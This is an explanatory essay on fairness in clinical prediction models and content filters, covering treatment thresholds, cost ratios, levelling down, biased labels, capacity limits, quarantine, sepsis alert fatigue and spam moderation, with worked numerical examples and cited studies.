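Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The software narrowed the gap between women and men partly by raising the rate for one sex and partly by lowering it for the other. Developers may not notice the lowering, because they usually report only the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on image recognition, where most fairness methods led classifiers to find a smaller share of the cases in every group. The toolkit tests used standard datasets on income and credit, so they show that the methods tend to level down, but not how often hospitals have done so.

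In a medical example from Mittelstadt and colleagues, a system for predicting lung cancer misses a larger share of future cancers in black patients than in white patients. The developer first flags more of the black patients the system was unsure about, which catches more cancers but also leads to some needless scans. At some point, flagging more would cause too many needless scans, and a gap may remain. The developer could then close it only by no longer flagging some white patients, which would miss cancers in white patients without catching any more in black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues support the first step and reject the second. They propose "levelling up", in which the developer sets a minimum standard for every group, such as a maximum false negative rate, without requiring the groups to be equal.

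But a lower false negative rate does not always help patients who bear both kinds of error. Suppose a hospital requires doctors to miss no more than 22% of cancers in either sex. In the chemotherapy example, the doctor would have to treat nine more men, which would lower the men's false negative rate but raise their total harm from 18 to 19.5.

In Mittelstadt and colleagues' lung cancer example, the first step helps instead because the system routinely underestimates black patients' risk. If a score of 10% means a true risk of 15% for a black patient, flagging black patients at a lower score holds them to the same threshold of true risk as everyone else. This follows from the argument for a shared threshold and doesn't depend on equalizing error rates.

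Some people may still reject the premise that fairness never requires a pointless loss. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that someone could treat a fairness rule as an end in itself. For example, an opponent of race-based medicine may hold that it is wrong to make decisions about a person based on her race, whatever the effects. Opponents also point to effects, such as encouraging the belief that races are inherently different, or deepening some patients' distrust of doctors. If race-blind screening reduces those harms, then some people gain from it, and their gain has to be weighed against the screenings that Asian patients miss. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find this a difficult choice. They see a much weaker case for requiring equal error rates in diabetes screening, which is hard to justify by its results.

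In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) ask whether it can be right to make a model work less well for an advantaged group in order to improve outcomes for a disadvantaged one, but they leave the question open. It doesn't arise in the chemotherapy example, because making the doctor's decisions worse for women doesn't help men.

### A disease that is deadlier in one group

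The cost ratio may differ between groups. Bakalar and colleagues consider a cancer that is more aggressive in women, so a missed case is more likely to kill. If c is 6 for women and still 4 for men, the women's threshold drops to 1/7, or about 14%, and the doctor should now also treat the six women at 17% risk. Treating them reduces the women's false negative rate from 22% to 11%, while the men's stays at 43%. The gap widens even though the doctor is doing the best she can for both sexes, because a false negative rate counts every missed cancer equally, however much harm it does.

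This objection does change the threshold, but it requires evidence that an error does more harm in one group. A higher base rate is not such evidence, because the patients' scores already reflect it.

An auditor can also work backwards from a hospital's decisions. If t is the implied threshold, the formula rearranges to c = (1 − t)/t. Bakalar and colleagues imagine a clinic that treats women from 25% risk upwards and men from 17%, which gives a c of 3 for women and 5 for men. The clinic might have a good reason to consider missed cancers worse for men. Or it might be overestimating men's risk by mistake, in which case it should correct the estimates. (With only four risk levels, the inference is loose. The decisions about women fit any c from 3 to 5, and those about men fit any c from 5 to 9. An auditor would need finer scores to be sure that the clinic treats the sexes differently.)

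### Patients who weigh the errors differently

Patients with the same disease and the same risk may also disagree about c. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that chemotherapy is a highly personal decision and give every patient the same cost ratio only to keep the example simple. Suppose two women each have a 25% chance of cancer. One dreads the treatment and considers a missed cancer only twice as bad as unnecessary treatment, so her threshold is 33% and she should decline. The other considers a missed cancer nine times as bad, so her threshold is 10% and she should accept. If the doctor uses c = 4 for both, the threshold is 20% and both are treated. Counting unnecessary treatment as 1, the first woman's expected cost is then 0.75, compared with 0.5 without treatment.

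*Shared decision-making* is the usual remedy. The doctor explains the risk and the treatment, and the patient decides according to her own priorities. Both women still need a calibrated estimate, but each applies her own threshold to it. The groups then share the rule that a patient is treated when her risk exceeds her own 1/(1 + c). If one group's members tend to worry more about side effects, fewer of them will choose treatment and their false negative rate will be higher. The doctor will have no reason to correct that difference.

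Giving each group a threshold based on its members' average preferences can deny treatment to patients who want it, even if it seems simpler. Suppose older patients mind chemotherapy more on average, so a hospital sets a higher threshold for everyone over 70. The hospital would then deny treatment to a 75-year-old who wants every chance of survival, when her doctor could have asked what she wanted.

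However, a hospital can't ask everyone in advance, so someone has to choose a default c to decide, for example, whom to invite for screening. It may make sense to err towards inviting people, because they can refuse a test they don't want but can't ask for one they never hear about.

Conversations have limits too. Chakradeo and colleagues, who worked with three clinicians and three patients with type 2 diabetes, report that some patients value detailed information about their risks, while others may find it confusing or frightening. Some clinicians have only 10 to 20 minutes per patient, including paperwork. Six people are too few to show how common these problems are, but the problems matter for fairness. If doctors explain the options less well to patients who know little about medicine, those patients' choices may reflect the poor explanation more than their own priorities. The solution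 is to explain the options better, because the hospital can't tell from a patient's refusal what she would have chosen if she had understood.

### Records that miss some of the sick

A model learns to predict disease from *labels*, which are records of who had it. If the labels are wrong, the model can appear calibrated when it isn't. The diabetes survey had two possible labels: whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the person, and the result of a blood test given to everyone surveyed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone and checked it against a label that combined both. The model underestimated risk in every group, and most of all for black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it took race and ethnicity into account. A likely reason is that people who see doctors less often are less likely to be diagnosed.

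Suppose doctors have diagnosed only half of the diabetes cases in some group. Patients in that group who score 1% have a true risk of 2%, so the clinic should screen them, but it doesn't because its threshold is 1.5%. Comparing false negative rates wouldn't reveal the problem if the clinic calculated them from the same records, because undiagnosed patients count as healthy in those records.

In principle, the clinic could halve the threshold for that group. But it would have to test a sample of patients to learn that half was the right correction, and those tests would give it better labels for retraining the model. So this objection is a reason to collect better data, and it doesn't weaken the argument for a shared implied threshold. Chakradeo and colleagues describe a similar case in which an American algorithm chose patients for preventive programmes by predicting their healthcare costs.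 Black patients had less access to care and therefore cost less than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few of them. Its developers fixed the problem by no longer using costs to measure need.

Accurate labels can also mislead if the outcome depends on how society treats the patient. A calculator introduced in 2007 estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. It predicted lower chances for African American and Hispanic women, and doctors who relied on it steered more of them towards another caesarean, which carries greater surgical risks and a longer recovery. Chakradeo and colleagues attribute the lower predictions to likely differences in income, education and insurance. The calculator's developers removed race from it in 2021.

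In the diabetes study, by contrast, leaving out race harmed patients. One difference between the two cases is what happens after the prediction. A high diabetes score leads to a blood test, which soon reveals whether the person is ill. A low score for vaginal birth could lead to an operation, after which nobody could find out whether a vaginal birth would have succeeded. The birth score can therefore keep influencing care without anyone discovering that it was wrong about a particular woman. Changing the threshold wouldn't remove the underlying disadvantage. That requires finding out why these women's chances are lower and improving them.

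### A score that is less informative for one group

None of the five premises requires the score to be equally useful for every group. Suppose the doctor in the chemotherapy example can still sort women into four risk levels but has no information that distinguishes one man from another. Every man gets a score of 22%, the base rate for men. The score is calibrated because 22% of the men have cancer. It is also above the 20% threshold, so the doctor treats all 32 men.

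She now misses no cancers in men, and their false negative rate of 0% looks better than the women's 22%. But 25 healthy men go through chemotherapy, and the men's total cost rises from 18 to 25. Moving the threshold can't help the men, who need a better test. Treating none of them would leave seven cancers untreated, at a cost of 28, so treating all of them is the best she can do with so little information. The men's loss does show up in net benefit, which falls from 0.078 to 0.023. Pfohl and colleagues likewise warn that checking calibration doesn't show whether a model is worse at telling patients apart in some groups.

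Comparing error rates can reveal such problems when the task should be equally difficult for every group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study of speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors when transcribing black speakers, probably because the training data included too few of them. There's no reason to expect one group's speech to be harder to transcribe than another's. But the distribution of disease risk often varies between groups, and error rates then differ even if the model is equally good for everyone.

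When a model serves one group poorly, one way to improve it is to train a separate model for that group. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, base their approach on two principles of medical ethics, doing one's best for the patient and doing no harm. They allow a model to use traits such as age or sex only if every group does at least as well as it would under a single model that ignores those traits, and at least as well as it would under any other group's model. If both conditions hold, no group has a reason to hide or misreport its membership.

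An invented case illustrates the benefit of using a separate model for each group. The signs that suggest disease in group A suggest health in group B. The data contain slightly more people from A, so a single model learns A's pattern and is wrong about 33% of A and 67% of B. Requiring equal accuracy makes it wrong about 50% of each group, which is no better than tossing a coin. Separate models are wrong about 33% of each group.

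Real groups are rarely so different, and a separate model has less data to learn from. Ustun and colleagues therefore split the patients step by step and use data held back from training to check whether any group would do better with another model. They discard the split if they find clear evidence of this. On records for diagnosing sleep apnoea, the method raised accuracy by up to 31 percentage points for one group. On lung cancer data, the largest improvement was about 3 points. The final test showed no group in either dataset that would have done better with another model.

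In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to medical images. They measured how well a model ranked images of skin cancer above images of harmless lesions, and found a gap of 13 percentage points between younger and older patients. Standard fairness methods narrowed the gap but made the model worse for both groups. Tan and colleagues instead train a specialised model for each group and use it only if it does better than the shared model on a separate set of patients. Since they can always fall back on the shared model, no group does worse on that set, though the guarantee extends to new patients only if they are similar to the patients in it.

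These methods need to know which group a patient belongs to, and the law may prevent a hospital from recording that. Chakradeo and colleagues point out that Denmark, for instance, tightly restricts the collection of data on race and ethnicity. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) presents a way to train separate models without that information.

Ustun and colleagues measure harm by accuracy, which treats both errors as equally bad, so their guarantee of no harm can miss a change that harms a group. Suppose a new model replaces ten false positives in some group with nine false negatives. It makes one fewer error and passes the test, but if a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive (c = 4), the harm to the group rises from 10 to 36. Hospitals should therefore compare the models by net benefit.

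Small groups get the weakest protection. A separate model trained on few patients is more likely to be worse than the shared one, and a test on few patients is less likely to detect the harm. Ustun and colleagues call their approach optimistic because it keeps a split unless there is enough evidence of harm. They also mention the opposite approach, which would keep the shared model until there was enough evidence that a split helped. That would protect a small group from a bad model of its own, but until the hospital had data on more of its members, the group would stay with a shared model that may serve it poorly.

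## Medical decisions whose errors fall on other people

The argument for one treatment threshold relied on the assumptions that each patient risks both errors and that treating her takes nothing from anyone else. Much of medicine fits these assumptions, but an error about one person can harm others when a hospital has too few places, a health authority quarantines travellers, or a ward's nurses answer alarms all day.

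### When places run out

Suppose the clinic in the chemotherapy example has only 16 places. With c = 4, the doctor wants to treat the 28 patients (18 women and 10 men) whose chance of cancer is 25% or 50%. She gives the places to the 10 women and 6 men whose chance is 50%. Eight of those 16 don't have cancer, and three of the 12 she turns away do. A needless treatment harms the patient who goes through it and may also keep out someone who needed the place.

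The threshold formula needs another term. Let m be what treating this patient takes from other people, on the scale where a false positive costs the patient 1. Treatment is worthwhile when pc > (1 − p) + m, which rearranges to

p > (1 + m)/(1 + c).

With no shortage, m is 0 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. In the clinic with 16 places, m is the benefit the next patient in line would have gained. That patient, at 25% risk, could expect to gain 0.25 from treatment (a 25% chance of avoiding a harm of 4, less a 75% chance of a harm of 1). The threshold therefore rises from 20% to 25%, and only patients above it get a place.

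The argument assumes that treating one patient takes nothing from another, which is false here. A single threshold still gives the greatest total benefit, but it is no longer the best threshold for each group. If the doctor moves a place from a woman at 50% to a man at 25%, the women lose 1.5 units of benefit and the men gain 0.25. This lowers the total, but the men gain, so the objection to levelling down doesn't rule it out. Whoever runs the clinic has to decide how much total benefit to give up for the sake of a particular group.

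The cost ratio now hardly matters. A doctor who thought a missed cancer eight times as bad as needless treatment would want to treat 46 patients instead of 28, but she would still treat the same 16. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments on several benchmark datasets. Its method weighs safety, efficiency and equity to choose one threshold for everybody, then switches to a stricter one if the first would exceed capacity. In the vast majority of configurations, capacity influenced the threshold more than the ethical weights did. The weights therefore have little effect when everyone faces the same threshold. If the thresholds can differ, someone still has to choose which group gets more of the places.

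### Subgroup net benefit

In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues work through that choice with British health records. They first need a measure that can compare groups. Ordinary net benefit can't do so, because it gives every group a score of 0 when nobody gets treatment, even though a group with more disease is then worse off. They therefore put the base rate back in:

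subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit.

The first two terms give the share of the group that is free of the disease. Lambda (λ) is the fraction of the disease's harm that the treatment removes in someone who has it, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. A group in which nobody has the disease and nobody gets needless treatment scores 1, and a group in which everyone is sick and untreated scores 0.

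In the original chemotherapy example, the women's net benefit was 0.125 and the men's 0.078. If chemotherapy cured every cancer it treated, the subgroup net benefit would be almost equal, at 0.860 for the women and 0.859 for the men. If it removed only half the harm, the figures would be 0.798 for the women and 0.820 for the men. The men would be better off because fewer of them have a disease that the clinic can only partly treat.

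The result for a whole population is the average of its groups' results, weighted by size. Without a capacity limit, changing the policy for women affects only women's results. A health service can therefore choose the best policy for each group and get both the highest average and the best possible result for the worst-off group. With a capacity limit, an extra place for one group has to come from another.

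The first case study sets no limit on how many people can be referred. It covers 477,558 people aged 40 to 70. The model predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors can refer them to a programme on diet and exercise. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues set the threshold at 15% and λ at 0.58, the reduction in risk that an earlier diabetes prevention programme had achieved. The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people, so one unit equals the benefit of sparing one person untreated diabetes.

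| Ethnic group | No programme | Programme guided by the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group gains, and the groups with the most diabetes gain most, although everyone faces the same threshold. The gap between white and Asian people shrinks from 421 to 373 units. Most of the inequality remains, as one would expect from a programme that reaches people only after their risk has risen. These results come from a model that used ethnicity as a predictor. A model without it underestimated Asian people's risk and left them 32 units worse off.

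A bad policy can also narrow the gap. Sending a random 5% of people to the programme would narrow the gap between white and Asian people by 25 units, but only because the needless referrals would harm both groups, and white people more than Asian people.

### Lung scans for 3% or 1% of people

The second case study concerns CT scans for lung cancer. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues divided 480,488 people into fifths by how deprived their area was, and predicted who would develop lung cancer within six years. They took 1.5% as the best threshold, the figure that British and American screening programmes use, and set λ at 0.20 because screening prevents only some of the deaths. At that threshold the model selects 4.8% of people for a scan. The most deprived fifth gains 5.0 units per 10,000 people, more than any other fifth.

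They then supposed that the health service could scan only 3% of people, or only 1%. They tried combinations of two thresholds between 1.5% and 10%, one for the most deprived fifth and one for everyone else. They kept the combinations where raising the average benefit for the whole population would lower the benefit for the most deprived fifth, and vice versa.

| Share of people the service can scan | Range in overall benefit | Range in benefit for the most deprived fifth |
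|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 2.8 |

(Both ranges are in units per 10,000 people.) Switching from the policy with the highest overall benefit to the one that most favours the deprived fifth therefore seems to reduce the overall benefit only slightly. With the 3% limit, that fifth gains 4.2 units and the average falls by 0.8.

The comparison makes the second policy look better than it is, because the average already includes the deprived fifth's gain. In a population of 10,000, the most deprived fifth is 2,000 people, and a gain of 4.2 per 10,000 gives them 0.84 units. The whole population ends up 0.8 units worse off, so the other 8,000 people must lose about 1.64. They therefore lose about two units for each unit the deprived fifth gains, or slightly more than two with the 1% limit.

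Those are averages over the whole move, and the first steps should involve a smaller loss for the same gain. At the policy with the highest total, giving a few more scans to the deprived fifth barely changes the total, so its members gain about as much as the others lose. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off could easily accept those first steps and refuse the last ones.

The service could also pay for more scans. If it scanned 4.8% of people instead of 3%, or 180 more per 10,000, it could use the 1.5% threshold for everyone and would not have to choose between the groups. The amounts at stake are small, and they depend on the assumed threshold and on λ.

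Chohlas-Wood and colleagues put a similar choice to 144 Americans, using an example from outside medicine. A city has a limited budget for free rides to court, and without a ride some people miss their hearings and risk jail. Black residents live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. In the researchers' simulation, spending $10,000 to get as many people to court as possible produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to black residents. Giving black residents half the rides produces 710. Only 19% of respondents chose the policy with the most appearances. The most common choice was to give black residents half the rides, matching their share of the population, and many people wanted to give them more. The researchers treat such a survey as one input to the decision, and add that it can be hard to identify whose preferences should count.

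### The care-management algorithm

American health systems used a commercial algorithm to fill programmes that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes had too few places, and the algorithm mistakenly measured patients' needs by their healthcare costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

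Obermeyer and colleagues found that the software predicted cost well for both races. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The premise about calibration therefore failed, because the scores were calibrated for cost but not for illness.

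A percentile cut-off admits a fixed share of patients, so the hospital could not correct the scores and admit more black patients without turning others away. When the software gave a white patient a higher score than her health warranted, she could take the place of a sicker black patient, so a false positive in one group could cause a false negative in the other. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated the correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off, one for one, with sicker black patients below it, until black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

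The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, but a working algorithm would have to predict them. When the researchers trained new models, black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% in the model that predicted cost and 26.7% in the one that predicted chronic conditions. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, but would have made up 29.2% if the programme had taken the patients with the worst predicted health. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting a combination of health and cost. This cut the number of extra chronic conditions among black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, from 48,772 to 7,758.

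A better target doesn't create more places, so the health system still has to decide who has the strongest claim to one. The programmes assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would also benefit most, but extra appointments might do more for someone whose diabetes is getting out of control than for someone already gravely ill. If so, the system has to choose between helping the sickest and helping those who would benefit most, even if it can predict illness perfectly.

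### Confining one person to protect others

Doctors and health authorities sometimes use predictions to decide whom to coerce. Paulus and Kent call such predictions "negatively" polar, and their examples include quarantine, involuntary commitment to a psychiatric hospital and screening for child abuse. In quarantine, a false positive confines a person who would have infected nobody, and a false negative releases someone who may infect others. The premise that each patient risks both errors therefore fails here. Even correctly quarantining an infected person takes away his liberty and may not benefit his health.

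The threshold depends on how much harm the person might do. Let K be what confinement costs him, and L the harm he would do to others if infected and free. Confinement costs K whether or not he is infected but prevents L only if he is, so it is worthwhile when pL > K, or

p > K/L.

(This is the usual formula in another form. A false positive costs K. A false negative costs L − K, because the infected person at least keeps his freedom. So c = L/K − 1, and 1/(1 + c) = K/L.)

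Suppose an infected traveller would infect two other people on average, and each infection is five times as bad as a period of quarantine. Then L is ten times K and the threshold is 10%. If most people are vaccinated and he would infect only 0.5 people on average, L is 2.5 times K and the threshold is 40%. An authority applying the rule would confine a traveller with a 20% chance of infection in the first case and release an identical traveller in the second.

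A doctor can ask a chemotherapy patient how she weighs the two errors and use her answer. Asking the traveller is less helpful, because if he thinks only of himself he will choose to go free at any level of risk. The authority has to decide how much liberty one person should lose to spare others a given danger. It can pay his lost wages, which moves part of K from him to taxpayers, many of whom the quarantine protects. The total stays about the same, and so does the threshold.

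Error rates also mean something different here. Paulus and Kent illustrate the conflict between fairness measures with an imaginary test whose false positive and false negative rates are both 20%. Suppose an authority used that test to decide on quarantine in two communities of 100 people.

| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 20 | 30 |
| Confined and infected | 16 | 24 |
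| Confined needlessly | 16 | 14 |
| Released while infected | 4 | 6 |

The error rates are equal, but a positive result is correct 50% of the time in the first community and 63% of the time in the second. Paulus and Kent calculate that for a result to be equally reliable in both, the second community's false positive rate would have to rise to about 39%. The authority would then needlessly confine about 27 of that community's 70 uninfected people.

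In a cancer clinic, a higher false positive rate can be worth accepting for the patients who face it, because the same policy makes a missed cancer less likely for each of them. The 27 uninfected people in quarantine get no such benefit from their own confinement. Like anyone else who might have caught the disease, they benefit only from the confinement of others. A difference in false positive rates is therefore a better sign of unequal burdens in quarantine than in chemotherapy. It doesn't prove that the burden is unfair, since the community that loses more liberty may also be the one the quarantine mainly protects.

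Doctors may commit a psychiatric patient because they fear he will harm himself or someone else. If the danger is to himself, both errors fall on him, though he may disagree with the doctor about how bad each one is. If the danger is to others, the reasoning about quarantine applies. A single "dangerousness" score would not distinguish the two, so a hospital must estimate each danger separately before it can say whose interests a commitment serves.

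### False alarms and nurses' time

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when the risk of sepsis looks high. A false alarm may mean little more than an extra check or a blood test for the patient, but it takes a nurse away from her other patients while she answers it.

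Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model scored a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.63), compared with 50% for a coin toss. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Those figures imply about seven false alerts for every correct one.

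Epic had reported much better results. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests in which the first model's scores ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

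Epic released a second version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed its use at four American health systems over 227,091 hospital visits. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis, depending on the health system. The old model's range was 7% to 14% at the same level of detection, so the new one produced roughly half as many false alarms for each case it caught.

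Staff still face many alerts. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off a long series of them. Wong and colleagues found that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. If staff answered them all and each took ten minutes, they would spend three and a half to almost six hours per case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces their number, but most of the remaining alerts are false. Silencing them could also hide a new warning about a patient who gets worse in that time.

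As in the clinic with 16 places, acting on one patient takes something from another, so the formula with m applies again. Suppose that missing a case of sepsis is 40 times as bad for a patient as a false alarm. If the hospital considers only that patient, the threshold is 1/41, or about 2.4%. If answering an alarm also harms the other patients as much as a false alarm harms her, then m = 1 and the threshold doubles to 4.9%. Unlike the clinic, a ward has no fixed limit, and m rises gradually as the staff get busier. A ten-minute interruption that does little harm on a quiet night may do a lot on a full ward. A hospital therefore has a reason to set a higher threshold when it is short of nurses, even though the patients' own risks are the same.

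More alarms may also make staff slower to respond to each one. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of their sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to fatigue and workload. A correctly flagged patient gains nothing from an alert that nobody reads. Lowering the threshold flags more of the patients with sepsis, but past some point the extra alarms could slow staff so much that the hospital treats fewer of those patients in time.

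Comparing demographic groups won't reveal this harm. Wong and colleagues checked the new model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences in performance beyond those that followed from how common sepsis was in each group. That is reassuring for the patients whom the model scores as possible sepsis cases, but the check doesn't cover the man in the next bed who waits longer for pain relief because his nurse is answering an alarm. He may belong to any demographic group, and nobody records his wait as an error.

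Good evidence on what he loses is scarce. Wong and colleagues counted alerts but didn't study whether they affected deaths or other patients' care. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, finds that studies deal inconsistently with who should receive an alert, what threshold should prompt action and whether staff can manage the workload.

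The benefits have had more attention. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of another system, TREWS, in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for other differences between patients. The study did not randomize how quickly clinicians responded, so some of that difference may have other causes.

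A hospital that sets a threshold for sepsis alarms therefore has to decide how much delay to other patients it will accept in exchange for an earlier warning, with only a rough idea of how long the delay is. It can avoid part of the choice by paying for a nurse whose only job is to answer the alarms. The cost then appears in the hospital's budget, where managers can compare it with other uses of the money.

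## When publishers bear one error and consumers the other

The clinical calculation started with the patient and added other people's losses as an extra term, but a spam filter has no equivalent of the patient. Publishers are mainly harmed when the filter wrongly removes their content, and consumers when it misses spam, so publishers want a more lenient filter than consumers do. Bakalar and colleagues conclude that somebody has to decide how much each side's losses count.

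### How far apart the two sides are

Each side also loses from the error that mainly hurts the other, because consumers miss the good posts that the filter removes and spam can crowd out an honest publisher's work. Meta's *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025) says stricter rules are needed partly because spam crowds out authentic creators. In 2024, Meta also took down more than 23 million profiles impersonating large content producers. An impersonator that the filter misses can draw followers away from the real producer.

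Without these overlaps, publishers would want the filter to remove nothing and consumers would want it to remove everything. The overlaps make both sides' preferences less extreme. Suppose honest publishers, as a group, mind one wrongful removal as much as 50 missed spam posts. If only their interests counted, c would be 0.02 and the threshold would be 98%. If consumers would accept two spam posts to keep one good one, their c would be 0.5 and their threshold 67%. The two sides would then agree about most posts and disagree about those with a 67% to 98% chance of being spam.

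### Four bands of posts

A hypothetical filter sorts 400 posts into four bands of 100. From the lowest band to the highest, 5%, 30%, 70% and 95% of the posts are spam. The platform removes whole bands, starting with the highest. The last three columns of the table give the weighted total of errors under different weights, with the less serious error counting as 1.

| Bands removed | False positives | False negatives | Cost if a false positive counts ten times | Cost if both count equally | Cost if a false negative counts ten times |
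|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Top one | 5 | 105 | **155** | 110 | 1,055 |
| Top two | 35 | 35 | 385 | **70** | 385 |
| Top three | 105 | 5 | 1,055 | 110 | **155** |
| All four | 200 | 0 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |

Every step down the table helps consumers and hurts publishers. Removing the second band spares consumers 70 spam posts but takes down 30 of the publishers' legitimate posts. Removing the third spares consumers only 30 spam posts and takes down 70 legitimate ones.

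A platform should remove one band if it gives false positives ten times the weight of false negatives (c = 0.1), two if it weights them equally (c = 1), and three if it gives false negatives ten times the weight of false positives (c = 10). The threshold formula gives the same answers, with thresholds of 91%, 50% and 9%. With only four bands, people can disagree about c and still choose the same policy, since any c between about 0.43 and 2.33 leads to removing two bands.

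Removing one band and removing three are equally accurate, with 110 errors each and 72.5% of the posts classified correctly, but the first wrongly removes five legitimate posts and the second 105. Removing two bands is more accurate, at 82.5%. A platform that chose it for that reason would in effect be setting c at 1, which is a judgement about publishers and consumers, not about how well the filter works.

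### What the cost ratio compares

The doctor and the platform use the same formula, but for a platform, choosing c means weighing one party's interests against another's. A doctor can settle the choice by asking the patient, but a platform can't settle it by asking the parties, because publishers will give a low number and consumers a higher one, and both will be reporting their own interests correctly.

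The argument against levelling down doesn't apply here either, because it rules out only changes that help nobody, and every move in the four-band example helps somebody. Even a policy of removing nothing is best for publishers who don't mind spam, so the platform can't reject it without deciding that consumers' losses matter enough to justify removing some content.

Evidence can still inform the choice. A platform can measure how much income a creator loses when a video disappears, or how many people stop using the service because of spam. But it can't measure how much a creator's lost income should count against a few wasted seconds for each of 10,000 readers. (Whether anyone should add up such losses at all is a further moral question.)

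Bakalar and colleagues accept that the weights are a choice and needn't reflect objective costs. They compare the platform to an umbrella manufacturer, which may concentrate on keeping people dry although cancer is much worse than rain. The comparison is too generous to the platform, because a platform that gives consumers little weight fills their feeds with spam, while an umbrella manufacturer doesn't give anyone cancer by ignoring it. They have a better case when they point out that platforms differ, and that some kinds of banned content may do more harm than others on the same platform. A forum for buying and selling may reasonably be stricter about spam than a forum for political argument. Stating c openly at least lets people see the choice and check whether the platform applies it consistently.

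A platform that uses a gentler measure than removal still has to choose between publishers' and consumers' interests. Lee and Sundaram (2026), in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, propose that users have software bid for places in one another's feeds. The platform removes no posts, but it taxes the bidding budgets of people who publish toxic or misleading ones. In simulations on a real social network, the auctions gave publishers 36.3% more of what they valued than other ways of ordering a feed did. The platform has to set the tax, and a higher tax favours consumers over publishers.

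### What a false positive costs the publisher

The harm from a wrongful flag depends on what the platform does next. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations* that channels breaking YouTube's spam rules get a warning or a strike, which affects their earnings. Three strikes within 90 days can end a channel.

A mistaken third strike therefore harms a publisher much more than a mistaken first one. Say that wrongly removing one video does its publisher 1 unit of harm and that leaving up a spam video does viewers 1 unit in total, so the threshold is 50%. Closing a legitimate channel might do its owner 50 units of harm, while leaving a spam channel open might do viewers 5, because the channel will publish more spam. Then c is 0.1, and YouTube should be 91% sure before it closes the channel. A system that uses one threshold for every strike is too quick to close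 channels, too slow to remove videos, or both.

In October 2026, YouTube was testing an alternative to closing channels immediately. It locked an eligible channel for 30 days, during which the owner could edit or delete the offending videos, or appeal. If a review rejected these changes, the owner could still save the channel by deleting every video on it. This helps publishers who broke the rules by accident more than those who broke none, who depend on the appeal because their videos may be most of what the channel is worth to them.

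Some penalties are milder than removal. Meta announced in 2025 that accounts posting long, distracting captions would reach only their own followers and earn no money from their posts. A creator whom Meta wrongly penalises keeps her followers but loses income and the chance to find new viewers. This false positive does less harm than a wrongful removal, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence.

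A filter may also penalize publishers it was not meant to target. In January 2026, YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers in a campaign against "AI slop", meaning low-quality videos made with AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that the campaign also hurts people who make their videos themselves but never appear on camera. YouTube is testing a survey that asks viewers to rate slop on a five-point scale. If it trains a filter on the answers, the consumers who see the slop that the filter misses will also help define what counts as slop, and a viewer who dislikes a video may call it slop even if a person made it.

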